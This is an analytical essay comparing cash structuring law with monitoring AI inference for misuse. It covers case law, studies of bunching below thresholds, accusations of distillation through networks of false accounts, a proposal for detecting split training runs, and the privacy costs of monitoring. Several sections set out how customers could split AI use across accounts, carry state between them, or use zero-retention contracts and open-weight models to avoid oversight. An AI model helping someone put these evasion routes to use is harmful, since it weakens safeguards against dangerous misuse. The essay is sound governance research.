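Congress created the offence in 1986, after some appeals courts had held that splitting cash to avoid reports wasn't a crime. Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, forbids splitting a transaction, or helping someone else split one, "for the purpose of evading" a report. It applies even if the money was obtained legally. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or taking part in a pattern of illegal activity worth more than $100,000 in a year. The section also covers reports required by special orders, so a customer on the Mexican border who split a payment to stay under a $1,000 threshold set by such an order would commit the same crime.

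Waldemar Ratzlaf's case tested how far this goes. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), he ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a Reno casino in October 1988 and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque, which a bank draws on its own funds, without a report. It then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. He bought eight cheques for $9,500 each and used them to pay off $76,000 of the debt. The government never claimed that the cash came from crime.

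A jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The law then punished only "willful" violations, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, took this to mean that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal. She wrote that people may split cash transactions for reasons that aren't wicked, such as fear that a report will lead burglars to them. One of her examples was a small business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, hoping to avoid a tax audit. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote in dissent that anyone who splits cash transactions to defeat a report already knows that the government wants the information.

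According to *2033. Structuring*, a section of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, the ruling forced the government to drop many pending cases because investigators had generally not gathered evidence of what suspects knew about the law. People already convicted also petitioned the courts. Congress removed the word "willfully" eight months after the decision. Prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant knew banks report large cash transactions and split the money to prevent a report.

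### Bunching below the line

Researchers can estimate how much splitting goes on without knowing who is doing it. They count transactions in narrow bands of size, fit a smooth curve to the bands well away from the threshold, and use the curve to predict how many transactions there would be near it if nobody were avoiding it. In simple form,

splitting ≈ (actual − expected, just below the line) + (expected − actual, just above it)

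Economists developed bunching estimation to study how people adjust their reported incomes to tax brackets. Nershi (2025), in *How strong are international standards in practice?*, applied it to cryptocurrency exchanges. Under an international standard adopted in 2019, exchanges are supposed to verify customers who trade $1,000 or €1,000 or more, and Nershi found that customers adjust the size of their trades to avoid the check.

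In a 2020 draft, *How Strong Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations in Practice?*, Nershi looked for the same excess below $700 and $1,300, where no rule applied, and didn't consistently find it. One British exchange applied the check at €1,000 whatever the currency. Its customers' trades into dollars clustered around $1,115, just under the dollar value of €1,000, while trades into Bitcoin, which the check didn't cover, showed no cluster. Bunching isn't proof of crime, since some people want privacy. Nershi also found no significant excess at American exchanges, so how much people split seems to vary a lot from place to place.

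When a threshold is secret, transactions may not bunch just below it. In *Searching for Smurfs* (smurfs are the people who carry the cash in structuring), Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023) examined about 300,000 transactions at Spar Nord, a Danish bank whose software uses confidential thresholds to raise alerts. They found no sign of bunching and concluded that there was no evidence the thresholds had leaked. The test assumes that launderers split transactions as little as they can, so it would miss anyone who stayed far below the thresholds. The study also covers only one bank, and Jensen and colleagues cite cases elsewhere of bank employees who helped criminals.

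An AI provider could run the same test on its customers' monthly totals. It would be a good way to find out whether a public threshold was causing widespread avoidance, but probably a poor way to find a few dangerous customers. In simulations, Jensen and colleagues reliably detected splitting when it affected 0.5 percent of transactions, but at 0.1 percent they detected it only in the larger of two data sets. If 100 dangerous customers each held ten of a provider's 10 million accounts, their accounts would make up 0.01 percent of the total. A larger sample would help, but the provider would then need to know the distribution of honest customers' totals to within about a hundredth of a percent.

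Splitting activity is also only one way to hide it. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024), a study of ten years of suspicious activity reports, found that reported structuring rose when cash businesses closed in the spring of 2020. Its explanation is that criminals had been mixing their cash with that of restaurants and shops. When those businesses closed, the criminals had no plausible reason for large deposits and had to make small ones.

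### Seizures from lawful businesses

American law also lets the government take structured money through civil forfeiture, a legal case against the money that doesn't require charging the owner with a crime. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that the IRS's criminal investigators had for years used this power mostly against people with lawful incomes.

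The auditors drew a random sample of seizures from fiscal 2012 to 2014. They could tell where the money came from in 278 cases, and in 252 of those (91 percent) the source was legal. Most of the owners ran businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations. The investigators established a tax violation in only 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million, or about $74,000 a case, from people it had not linked to any crime other than structuring.

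The seizures relied mainly on patterns in bank records. Of 235 case files, 209 listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000. A judge would approve a seizure based on such a list, and agents usually interviewed the owner afterwards. In 54 of 229 interviews, the owner offered a reasonable explanation, such as an insurance policy that limited how much cash the business could carry. In 43 of those 54 cases, the auditors found no evidence that agents had considered the explanation. Some owners plainly weren't hiding, since 68 of the 235 files also included transactions above $10,000.

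The IRS was on firm legal ground. In 166 of the interviews, the owner admitted deliberately keeping transactions under $10,000. Richard Weber, who headed the investigators, replied that the programme "never violated the structuring laws", which do not distinguish between legal and illegal sources of money, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. TIGTA objected that the investigators' own manual described the purpose of seizures as disrupting criminal enterprises. Some prosecutors' offices had encouraged "quick hit" seizures that ended in a negotiated settlement. A judge ruled on the case of only one of the 252 owners, and she won because the government had missed a deadline.

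The agencies also gained financially. The government kept $57.5 million from civil structuring seizures made in fiscal 2012 to 2015 and shared 44 percent of it with other agencies, nearly all of them state and local.

In October 2014, the month *The New York Times* reported on the seizures, the IRS stopped pursuing money from legal sources except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with civil structuring seizures fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 the next year. In 2016 the IRS began sending former owners letters, about 1,861 in all, inviting them to ask for their money back. It had received 454 petitions by the time of the audit, which had recommended that it simply return the money.

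Congress made the change permanent in July 2019. According to Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money*, the IRS can now seize structured money only if it came from an illegal source or the owner split it to hide another crime, and the agency must notify the owner within 30 days and allow a hearing. Institute for Justice (2019), whose lawyers had brought several of the cases, noted that two of the men the original bill was named after had waited years for their money, and that prosecutors had never charged either of them. But the limit, now in the U.S. Code, names only the IRS and does not change the crime of structuring.

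### How inference divides

Ratzlaf's eight cheques were worth as much to the casino as one cheque for $76,000, so he lost only time by splitting the payment. Whether a customer loses anything by splitting inference depends on the task.

Independent attempts at a task can be split across accounts as effectively as cash. If the customer can check the answers, the chance of success is the same whether one account makes all the attempts or 20 accounts share them. In other work, the agent has to carry forward everything it has learned so far. An agent working its way into a network, for example, needs to remember which machines it has already reached.

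| Activity | What happens when it is split into separate pieces | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | No loss of value | Ratzlaf's cheques |
| Expert questions | Results improve | Ten runs in place of one raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam from 42 to 61 percent |
| Very hard mathematics | Little change, and worse for some models | The same split moved FrontierMath scores from 63 to 65 percent |
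| Agents that share notes | Each does worse alone | Lone agents averaged 52 points on one task, and teams of ten averaged 79 |
| A long intrusion | Small pieces all fail | No model finished AISI's simulated network attack on less than 30 million tokens |

Suppose a job needs at least M tokens in one connected run, and a customer divides T tokens among k runs that share nothing. The customer has a chance only if

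T / k ≥ M

Unlike cash, a job done by an AI model has a minimum useful size, M, which is the number of tokens an account needs to finish it. For AISI's simulated attack, M is about 30 million tokens with the models tested. A customer with 300 million tokens and a threshold of 100 million per account could use four accounts with 75 million each, and every one would have enough to finish. Under a threshold of 20 million, the customer would need at least 16 accounts, and none would have enough. A threshold therefore resists splitting only when it is below M for the job it is meant to catch, and M falls as models improve.

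Regulators should assume, though, that some customers who split a job across accounts will find ways to carry its state from one account to another. The accounts will then have matching content, which a provider can look for, but doing so reduces customers' privacy. The sizes in the table come from tests of separate runs, and nobody seems to have measured how much capability a customer loses by spreading one connected job across accounts.

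### Networks of false accounts

The best-documented splitting of AI use so far has been for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the companies used resellers who run large networks of accounts. One network reportedly had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers, much as launderers mix drug money with a restaurant's takings.

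Distillation is easy to split across accounts because each exchange is useful on its own. The 16 million exchanges average about 670 per account. If each produced 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, the campaign used 32 billion tokens in total, but the average account used only about 1.3 million. A programmer who uses 10 million tokens a month would look like a much heavier user than the average account.

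Anthropic found the accounts by their behaviour. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent matching traffic at coordinated times. Across the campaigns, very similar prompts arrived tens of thousands of times and concentrated on a few valuable skills, such as coding and tool use. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

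These are one company's accusations against three competitors, which had not replied publicly when TechInformed reported them. The accounts were used to get round a ban on Chinese customers without being noticed, not to avoid a reporting threshold, since none exists. But anyone who can assemble 20,000 accounts for that purpose could do the same to stay under a threshold.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies made a similar charge, accusing six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one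 factor among several.

The Chinese defence is partly right. Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate, and AI companies routinely use it on their own models. It isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing products. But the defence doesn't address the complaint about false accounts.

### A proposal for finding split training runs

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (2026), Seferis and Fist propose a way to catch developers who divide up a training run to stay under a legal threshold. A developer might run the pieces one after another, run them side by side, or disguise them as some other kind of computing. Seferis and Fist rely on five assumptions:

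1. Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model.
2. These companies can record the chips, time, power and network traffic of each job without reading the customer's code or data.
3. They know who their customers are.
4. They can report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using coded identifiers in place of names.
5. A developer wants the model within a reasonable time, at most about 18 months.

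The method first sorts jobs by comparing each job's total operations, speed and bandwidth between machines with a limit for each. It treats a job that exceeds any of these limits as possible training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging jobs from 10^24, so that a piece one hundredth the size of the full training run still counts. Disguising a job doesn't help much at this stage, because a developer can add fake activity but can't remove the computation that training needs.

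The second step adds up one customer's flagged jobs. Jobs that follow one another count together, and so do jobs that run side by side if they exchange a lot of data, as the parts of a training run normally must. The customer faces an inspection if the total or the combined speed is too high.

The speed limit is there to cause delay. Seferis and Fist accept that they can't stop a determined developer altogether, and count the method as a success if evasion stretches training to three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date. Their rule implies a limit of

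10^26 FLOP / 3 years ≈ 10^18 FLOP per second

At the speed Heim and colleagues assume for real training runs, the threshold is equivalent to about 5,000 H100 chips. A developer who stayed under it would need three years for a run that normally takes about 90 days.

The proposal hasn't been tested on real cloud data. Seferis and Fist note that it fails when training is split into parts that exchange almost no data. Researchers have cut the traffic between sites about 500-fold, but only for small models on a few dozen chips. The third assumption also looks optimistic. Seferis and Fist write that cloud companies already have to collect identity details, but the American draft rule on verifying foreign customers never became final. That could weaken the second step, which adds up only the jobs it can trace to one customer.

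### Which assumptions fail for inference

| Assumption | For inference |
|---|---|
| Few hosts | Fails, except for the leading closed models |
| Usable records | Holds for quantities, but they reveal little about purpose |
| Known customers | Weak, as the false Claude accounts show |
| Shared reports | Possible, but sellers have no common customer number |
| A need for speed | Fails, because the job is small enough to finish quickly |

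The number of hosts matters because Seferis and Fist rely on the assumption that every piece passes through a company that reports. Many firms sell tokens or rent out enough chips for a serious attempt at a hard problem, and customers can run open-weight models on their own machines. Only a few firms sell the leading closed models, so the assumption is more reasonable for those models.

Delay works much less well. A $100,000 chip rental buys about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, one twenty-fifth of the level at which the proposal would flag a job. Finishing the job in 60 hours takes about 830 chips, which is also far below the speed limit. Even a stricter limit would have less effect here than on training. Under a threshold of 100 million tokens a month, an honest customer with one account would need seven months to use 650 million tokens. But an attack on a cipher would be just as useful seven months later,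 unless the cipher's users had replaced it by then.

The test for jobs that run side by side also fails. Jobs that exchange no data are the one case that defeats the proposal for training, and running independent attempts at a problem, which don't need to exchange data, is an ordinary way to use inference.

Inspecting false alarms would also cost more. Seferis and Fist prefer to flag too much, on the grounds that only a few companies can pay for frontier training and inspecting them is cheap. A threshold of 10^22 FLOP would flag the $100,000 customer, but also everyone who rents more than about $25,000 worth of chips.

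Adding up each customer's activity across companies over a moving window of time is one useful method that does carry over from financial monitoring. For inference, it would have to rely on identity, shared payment details and similar behaviour, because data traffic between jobs does not show whether they are connected. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators of suspicious accounts with other AI labs, cloud companies and the authorities.

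### Should splitting AI use be an offence?

A law against splitting would let regulators bring a case against someone whose real purpose they couldn't prove. It would also cover a lot of innocent behaviour. Software firms keep separate accounts for separate projects or clients, and buy from two providers in case one goes down. A mathematician might use several accounts to hide an idea from rivals. If investigators could freeze accounts based on usage patterns alone, as the IRS did with bank accounts, they would probably freeze many of these people's accounts first, since honest customers don't try to hide the pattern.

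Adding up activity across accounts makes punishment less necessary. In 87 of the 235 files that the Treasury's auditors examined, the bank had added up a day's transactions and filed a CTR despite the splitting, usually without the customer realizing. A provider that links accounts well can also defeat splitting without accusing anyone, and it can ask the customer for an explanation before restricting service. It could also set confidential alert levels below the public threshold, as the Danish bank does, so that a customer who stays just under the published figure can't be sure of going unnoticed.

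If structuring is made an offence, the people who sell access through false accounts are a better target than the customers who hold two or three. American law already punishes those who "assist in structuring". A reseller with 20,000 accounts in invented names is much easier to distinguish from a lawful business than a software firm with an account for each client is.

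## What monitoring costs in privacy

To find accounts that split their use, a provider has to monitor all its customers, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. A bank doing this sees amounts, dates and names, but a model provider also holds what its customers wrote, which may include a medical worry, an unpublished proof or a company's source code. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests affects privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law on it lags well behind the technology.

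### How bank records lost constitutional protection

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. When the Bank Secrecy Act made banks keep records that investigators could later collect, a bank, a bankers' association, several depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union sued. A lower court accepted the record-keeping but blocked the requirement to report domestic transactions, because the act could have let the Treasury demand details of almost any payment.

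In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court lifted the block. It judged only the Treasury's regulations, which covered cash above $10,000, and not everything the act might allow. According to the opinion as published by FindLaw, the Treasury had also narrowed its record-keeping rules, first requiring banks to copy every cheque and then only those above $100. The Court rejected the banks' objections to the cash reports but didn't decide the depositors' claim, because no depositor had said they moved more than $10,000 in cash. Two of the six justices in the majority added that a much wider reporting rule would raise serious constitutional questions.

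The depositors' side lost in the Supreme Court two years later, in *United States v. Miller* (1976). After firemen found a distillery and untaxed whiskey in a Georgia warehouse, agents subpoenaed the tenant's two banks, which handed over his records without telling him. The Court held by seven votes to two that the records belonged to the banks and that cheques were "not confidential communications". It reasoned that a depositor who reveals his affairs to a bank takes the risk that the bank will pass them on. In 1979 the Court extended this reasoning, known as the third-party doctrine, to the telephone numbers a person dials. But in a footnote to *Miller*, the Court distinguished the narrow subpoenas in that case from a wide-ranging inquiry into "intimate areas" of someone's life.

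Congress restored some protection with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. Federal agencies must generally use a subpoena, warrant or formal request to get a customer's records, and the customer normally gets notice and a chance to object in court. The act doesn't apply to state police. It also exempts the reports that banks must file under the Bank Secrecy Act, so a customer gets no notice of a suspicious activity report.

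*Miller* is still the law for financial data. The Supreme Court declined to hear a lawsuit by a Coinbase customer whose records the cryptocurrency exchange had given to the tax authorities (Accounting Today, *SCOTUS rebuffs bid to protect Coinbase user data from IRS*).

### Data in the cloud after *Chatrie*

The Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that police need a warrant to get seven days of the location records that mobile phone companies keep. These records reveal far more about a person than cheques do, and people who carry a phone don't really choose to share them.

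In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court extended this to data that people store with a technology company. Police investigating a 2019 credit union robbery in Virginia obtained a warrant requiring Google to produce location data for every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. Google eventually gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The data came from Location History, a feature that logged a phone's position about every two minutes.

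The government argued that Chatrie had shared the location data by switching the feature on, and that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. On 29 June 2026 the Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. It reasoned that people don't give up their privacy by doing ordinary things on a phone, and that the Fourth Amendment sets no minimum amount of data for a search. The majority compared the log to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when they are stored on Google's servers. It also repeated that location data differ from bank records, so it did not overturn *Miller*. The case went back to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

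### Are prompts letters or bank records?

A customer's token total looks like a bank record, because the provider creates it for billing, as the customer expects. The text of a prompt is harder to classify.

EFF, a digital-rights group, compares a chat log to a diary and says the government needs a warrant to read the log. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), lawyers who advise defendants, reach the same conclusion in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*. They concede that *Chatrie* is about location and doesn't settle the matter by itself. They rely mainly on *United States v. Warshak*, a 2010 appeals court decision that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails held by a commercial provider. Like an email, a prompt is a message that someone writes and entrusts to a company. It often reveals more than a web search because people write out their reasoning in it.

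The opposing case starts from the third-party doctrine. In 2025 Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally can't expect privacy in their Google search records, according to Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole. Courts have disagreed about whether AI chats are confidential in litigation. A federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant's conversations with Claude were not privileged, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed disclosure to the government. On the same day, a Michigan judge protected the ChatGPT prompts of a woman representing herself, as Dykema's *Can the Government Seize Your AI Prompts?* (2026) recounts. The two AI rulings concern legal privilege, which is narrower than the constitutional right to privacy.

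Text exchanged with a model seems more like a letter than a cheque. A bank has to read a cheque to pay it, and the cheque contains little beyond a name and a sum. But monitoring could weaken the comparison with letters. The *Warshak* court said that a provider's mere ability to read emails didn't remove their protection, but that an agreement to "audit, inspect, and monitor" them might. If a law made every model provider announce that it inspects all prompts, the government could later argue that nobody using the service expected privacy.

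The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) reported in May that no federal court had decided whether the Constitution protects chat histories. In the meantime, much of their protection depends on the Stored Communications Act of 1986. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that the act covers AI companies and that prompts and answers are the "contents" of communications, for which investigators need a warrant. Courts have long treated what people type into a website's form as contents, even though a machine receives it. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it hands over what users wrote. xAI's policy is looser and also mentions subpoenas and court orders.

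The same act generally forbids companies that serve the public from volunteering customer records, including plain usage data, to the government. There are exceptions, such as for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. The emergency exception fits OpenAI's referrals over violence, but not a report that someone is attacking a cipher. A scheme for reporting heavy inference would therefore probably need an act of Congress, even if every provider wanted to take part.

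Congress could require companies to report totals much more easily than it could require them to inspect text, because courts tend to treat a private company's search as the government's own if the law compels it. The law on child sexual abuse material avoids this problem by making companies report the material they find without requiring them to search for it.

### Searching from a prompt to a person

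In 2025, investigators used the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data to look for a user by the text of a prompt. An undercover agent in a child exploitation case knew the suspect only by an online username. The suspect had mentioned asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Investigators used that prompt and its answer to identify the account, and OpenAI responded to the warrant with a spreadsheet of data, according to Stanford CIS (2025).

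That warrant sought one person, but a company that can find one account from a prompt can probably list everyone who asked a given question. Google's experience shows how fast requests for such lists can grow. It received its first warrant for all phones near a crime scene in 2016, 982 of them in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Pfefferkorn notes that these grew to over a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States. In July 2025 Google moved Location History onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants.

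An inference monitor that labelled everyone's work by subject would make such searches easier, because investigators could ask for every customer whose work was labelled "cryptography" without knowing any prompts.

### Europe protects the metadata too

European law gives less weight to the line between content and metadata. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, may collect only what its purpose requires, and must delete the data once that purpose has ended. A statute ordering companies to monitor can supply the legal basis, but the EU's Court of Justice can strike the statute down if it intrudes on privacy more than necessary.

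In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies record who contacted whom, when and from where, and keep the records for between six months and two years. The records didn't include what people said, but the court found that, taken together, they could reveal a great deal about people's private lives. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it ruled that governments can't order blanket retention of this kind even to fight serious crime. They may order it for a limited time when national security faces a serious threat, or order retention that targets particular groups or places.

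EU banks must still identify customers, report suspicions and keep records for five years. European courts therefore seem more willing to accept identity checks and narrowly triggered reports than a log of what everyone does. No court has yet decided whether this reasoning applies to AI companies. If it does, a duty to report only customers above a high usage threshold would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than a duty to keep a record of every request.

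### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In 2012 the SEC, the US stock market regulator, ordered the exchanges to build one database that follows every order in US stocks and listed options from the moment a broker receives it, through any change or cancellation, to the final trade. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that investigators previously had to piece together trading data from separate systems, which was slow and prone to error. The exchanges reported the system complete in July 2024.

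The SEC had estimated running costs of about $55.8 million a year, but the 2025 budget was more than $248 million, partly because trading generated far more data than expected. The plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. Cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million. An amendment approved in March 2026 lets the exchanges delete data older than three years, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026).

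The original design also linked trades to named investors. *Government in the Dark*, from the brokers' trade association SIFMA, objected that the SEC was collecting personal information on every investor, whether or not they had broken any rule. SEC Commissioner Peirce called the system "expensive, contentious, and perilous to privacy" in *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns* (2026). Investors also sued, and a federal court has kept their case on hold while the agency reconsiders.

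The SEC removed the personal data in stages:

| Date | What the exchanges no longer had to collect |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Social security and taxpayer numbers, dates of birth and account numbers of individuals |
| February 2025 | Names, addresses and years of birth of Americans |
| January 2026 | The same details for foreigners, and names and addresses of companies; exchanges may also delete the details already stored |

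The database still records trades under a code for each customer, so a regulator can follow one person's trading across several brokers without knowing who it is. To learn the customer's name, the regulator has to ask the broker, which has ten business days to answer a standard request. The SEC is still asking whether recording trades threatens civil liberties even without names.

For AI, a code of this kind would let a central office add up one customer's use across several providers while each provider kept the names. The office would learn a name only after the total crossed a threshold. A thief who stole the central file would get no list of customers, though a distinctive pattern of use could still point to a particular company.

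In its release, the SEC also asks whether to raise the thresholds for registering as a large trader fivefold, to 10 million shares or $100 million a day. The exchanges have already dropped large traders' identification numbers from the database to save money, so the two systems no longer connect directly.

### Five levels of data

An inference monitor doesn't have to keep everything a provider sees. The levels below are ordered from least to most intrusive, and each includes the record a cipher attacker might leave.

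| Level | What the attacker's record might show | What it is good for | What it exposes about lawful customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals per customer | 650 million tokens in March | Thresholds, registration, adding up across providers | The size and growth of a business |
| Timing | 20 accounts active in the same hours | Finding linked accounts and short bursts | Working hours and habits |
| Workload label | "Mathematics" | Telling routine coding from other heavy use | Sensitive categories, such as health or law |
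| Automated summary | "Looks for symmetries in a signature scheme" | Deciding whether to open an investigation | The idea someone is working on |
| Full text | Every prompt and answer | Judging intent, giving evidence, settling appeals | Everything the customer wrote |

Timing looks harmless but can give away subject matter. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that someone watching encrypted traffic could often tell whether a user was asking a chatbot about a chosen topic, using only the size and timing of the packets of data. (The topic in their test was the legality of money laundering.)

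The middle levels are the most awkward. A label is easy to produce and reveals little, but the HAWK attack would probably have received the label "mathematics", along with thousands of students' homework. A summary could distinguish the attack from the homework, but it would also record the researcher's unpublished idea. Someone who stole a file of such summaries would have a digest of the most valuable work on the service, which might be worth more than the raw text.

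Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, suggest that monitoring hardware built into chips should record only a few critical facts, such as whether a training run has passed a compute threshold, and not the data used in training. They expect companies to resist even this. They recall that in 2016 Apple fought an FBI demand to help unlock a terrorism suspect's iPhone, and that the FBI got in with outside help before a court settled the question.

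Under the same principle, a regulator of inference would routinely receive only totals, and only for customers above the threshold. Providers would use timing and labels themselves to link accounts and pick out cases, and would produce a summary or the text only for a flagged account. This would make detection weaker, because the regulator would see nothing about a customer who stays below the threshold and uses one account.

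### What providers keep

Providers already delete text on a schedule. OpenAI and Google keep their abuse-monitoring logs for 30 to 90 days. Under terms published in 2025, Anthropic keeps consumer chats for 30 days, or for five years if the user lets it train on them. It may keep text flagged as breaking its rules for up to two years, and safety classifier scores for up to seven. A score can therefore remain on file for years after the conversation has been deleted, when nobody can check whether it was right.

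Some business customers, such as hospitals and law firms, negotiate zero-retention contracts, under which the provider processes a request and doesn't store the text. The provider still keeps their token totals, because it has to bill them. Software can also check each request as it passes, and Anthropic's terms let the company keep the results of those checks even for zero-retention customers. But the provider can't go back and read old requests. If someone used a model to find a flaw in a widely used cipher and the flaw came to light six months later, the provider could tell which zero-retention customers had used a lot of tokens, but not what any of them had asked.

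A provider could refuse zero retention for its strongest models. That would close a gap attackers might seek out, but it would also keep those models from hospitals that can't store patient data on someone else's servers. The provider could instead offer zero retention only to customers whose identity it had verified.

A court can also override a deletion schedule. In May 2025 a judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats that users had deleted and sessions they had marked as temporary, as Suarez and Mieczkowski explain. It did not cover customers with zero-retention contracts, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. The court later stopped requiring OpenAI to preserve new chats, but what it had already saved stayed available to the litigants. In January 2026 another judge upheld an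 order that OpenAI hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

Any rule that made providers keep text longer would give litigants and police more to request, whatever the rule's original purpose. Usage totals are safer to keep for years. A retention rule could therefore follow the bank model and have providers keep totals for five years, but text for only weeks unless a reviewer has flagged it.

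### Analysis without reading

In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that partly avoids the problem. Clio uses Claude to extract the topic and other features of each conversation, then groups similar conversations and describes each group without identifying details. It discards groups that contain too few accounts. Staff browse the descriptions without reading the conversations. In one case Clio revealed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules.

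Clio can help find an attacker who splits work across accounts, but not one who uses a single account. It is designed to drop tiny groups, and a customer who works on a cipher from one account would fall into such a group. If the same customer used 20 accounts, the group might reach the minimum size and show up.

Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee used in published statistics, has the same limit in a stricter form. It requires that adding or removing any one account changes the probability of any result by at most a fixed factor:

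P(result with the account) ≤ e^ε · P(result without it)

Here ε is a number the designer chooses, and a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. Suppose ε is 1 and an alarm goes off by mistake 1 percent of the time. If a real attacker uses one account, no alarm with the same guarantee and false alarm rate can go off more than 2.7 percent of the time, because e is about 2.7. For 20 accounts acting together, the factor becomes e^20, or about 485 million, so the guarantee no longer limits detection. Methods that hide every individual can show a regulator how people use AI, and may expose large networks, but they can't find one dangerous customer.

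A provider could instead run its detector inside a trusted execution environment, the sealed part of a processor described earlier. The detector would scan every conversation but output only flags, and a human reviewer could read a conversation only if it was flagged. Customers could use the signed statement to check that the sealed code was the approved version.

These sealed environments can be breached. In October 2025 academic researchers extracted secret keys from them with equipment costing under $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, but the provider has that access. A signed statement also reassures customers only if someone they trust has examined the code. Publishing the detector would help attackers practise against it, so an independent auditor would probably have to inspect it in private.

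Someone still has to decide when a person may read the text. When a detector wrongly flags a customer, staff read that customer's conversations. A detector that runs only on the heaviest users produces far fewer wrong flags, so a usage threshold can protect privacy as well as trigger reports. Providers could limit the intrusion further by showing reviewers only the flagged passage at first, requiring a second person's approval to open the rest, and logging every access for an outside auditor.

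None of these techniques controls what the detector looks for. Anthony (2026), of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told a House committee in May that the purpose of American financial surveillance has shifted from fighting tax evasion to fighting drugs, then terrorism, and more recently towards fraud and immigration. The Bank Secrecy Act allowed this from the start, because it covers records useful in any "criminal, tax, or regulatory" investigation. A sealed detector built to find attacks on ciphers could look for political organising after a software update, and customers would learn of the change only if the auditor was free to tell them. A law on inference monitoring could instead list the harms a provider may search for and bar investigators from using the results for anything else.

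## Inference outside the monitored clouds

The monitoring described so far depends on a company that controls the user's access to the machine and keeps a record. In four situations there is no such company, or it has no reason to cooperate.

| Where the inference runs | Financial counterpart | Who might still have a record |
|---|---|---|
| A downloaded model on private chips | Cash kept at home | Whoever sold the chips |
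| A provider in a country without monitoring rules | An offshore bank | The provider, and its own government |
| A network of volunteers' machines | Cryptocurrency | Each participant, for a fragment |
| Inside the AI company that built the model | A bank trading with its own money | The company |

### Downloaded models and the price of running them

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and trail the best closed ones by some months. Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months in October 2025. The 73-fold yearly fall in costs that Ruiloba Portilla found gives a rough way to turn such a delay into a price. If an open model performs like the best closed model of m months ago, its user pays about

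73^(m/12)

times as much for the same result. That is 2.9 times for a three-month gap and 8.5 times for six months. A job that costs $100,000 on the best closed model would then cost between about $290,000 and $850,000 on an open one. The estimate covers only jobs that the older model could do at some price, and the 73-fold rate comes from benchmark scores, which may be a poor guide to attacks on ciphers.

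In his Forethought essay, Ord argued that inference scaling would make open-weight models less dangerous. If a model needs a lot of inference to match one whose ability comes from training, every user has to pay for that inference, whereas the developer has already paid for the training. A thief who steals a closed model's weights would have to pay for the inference too.

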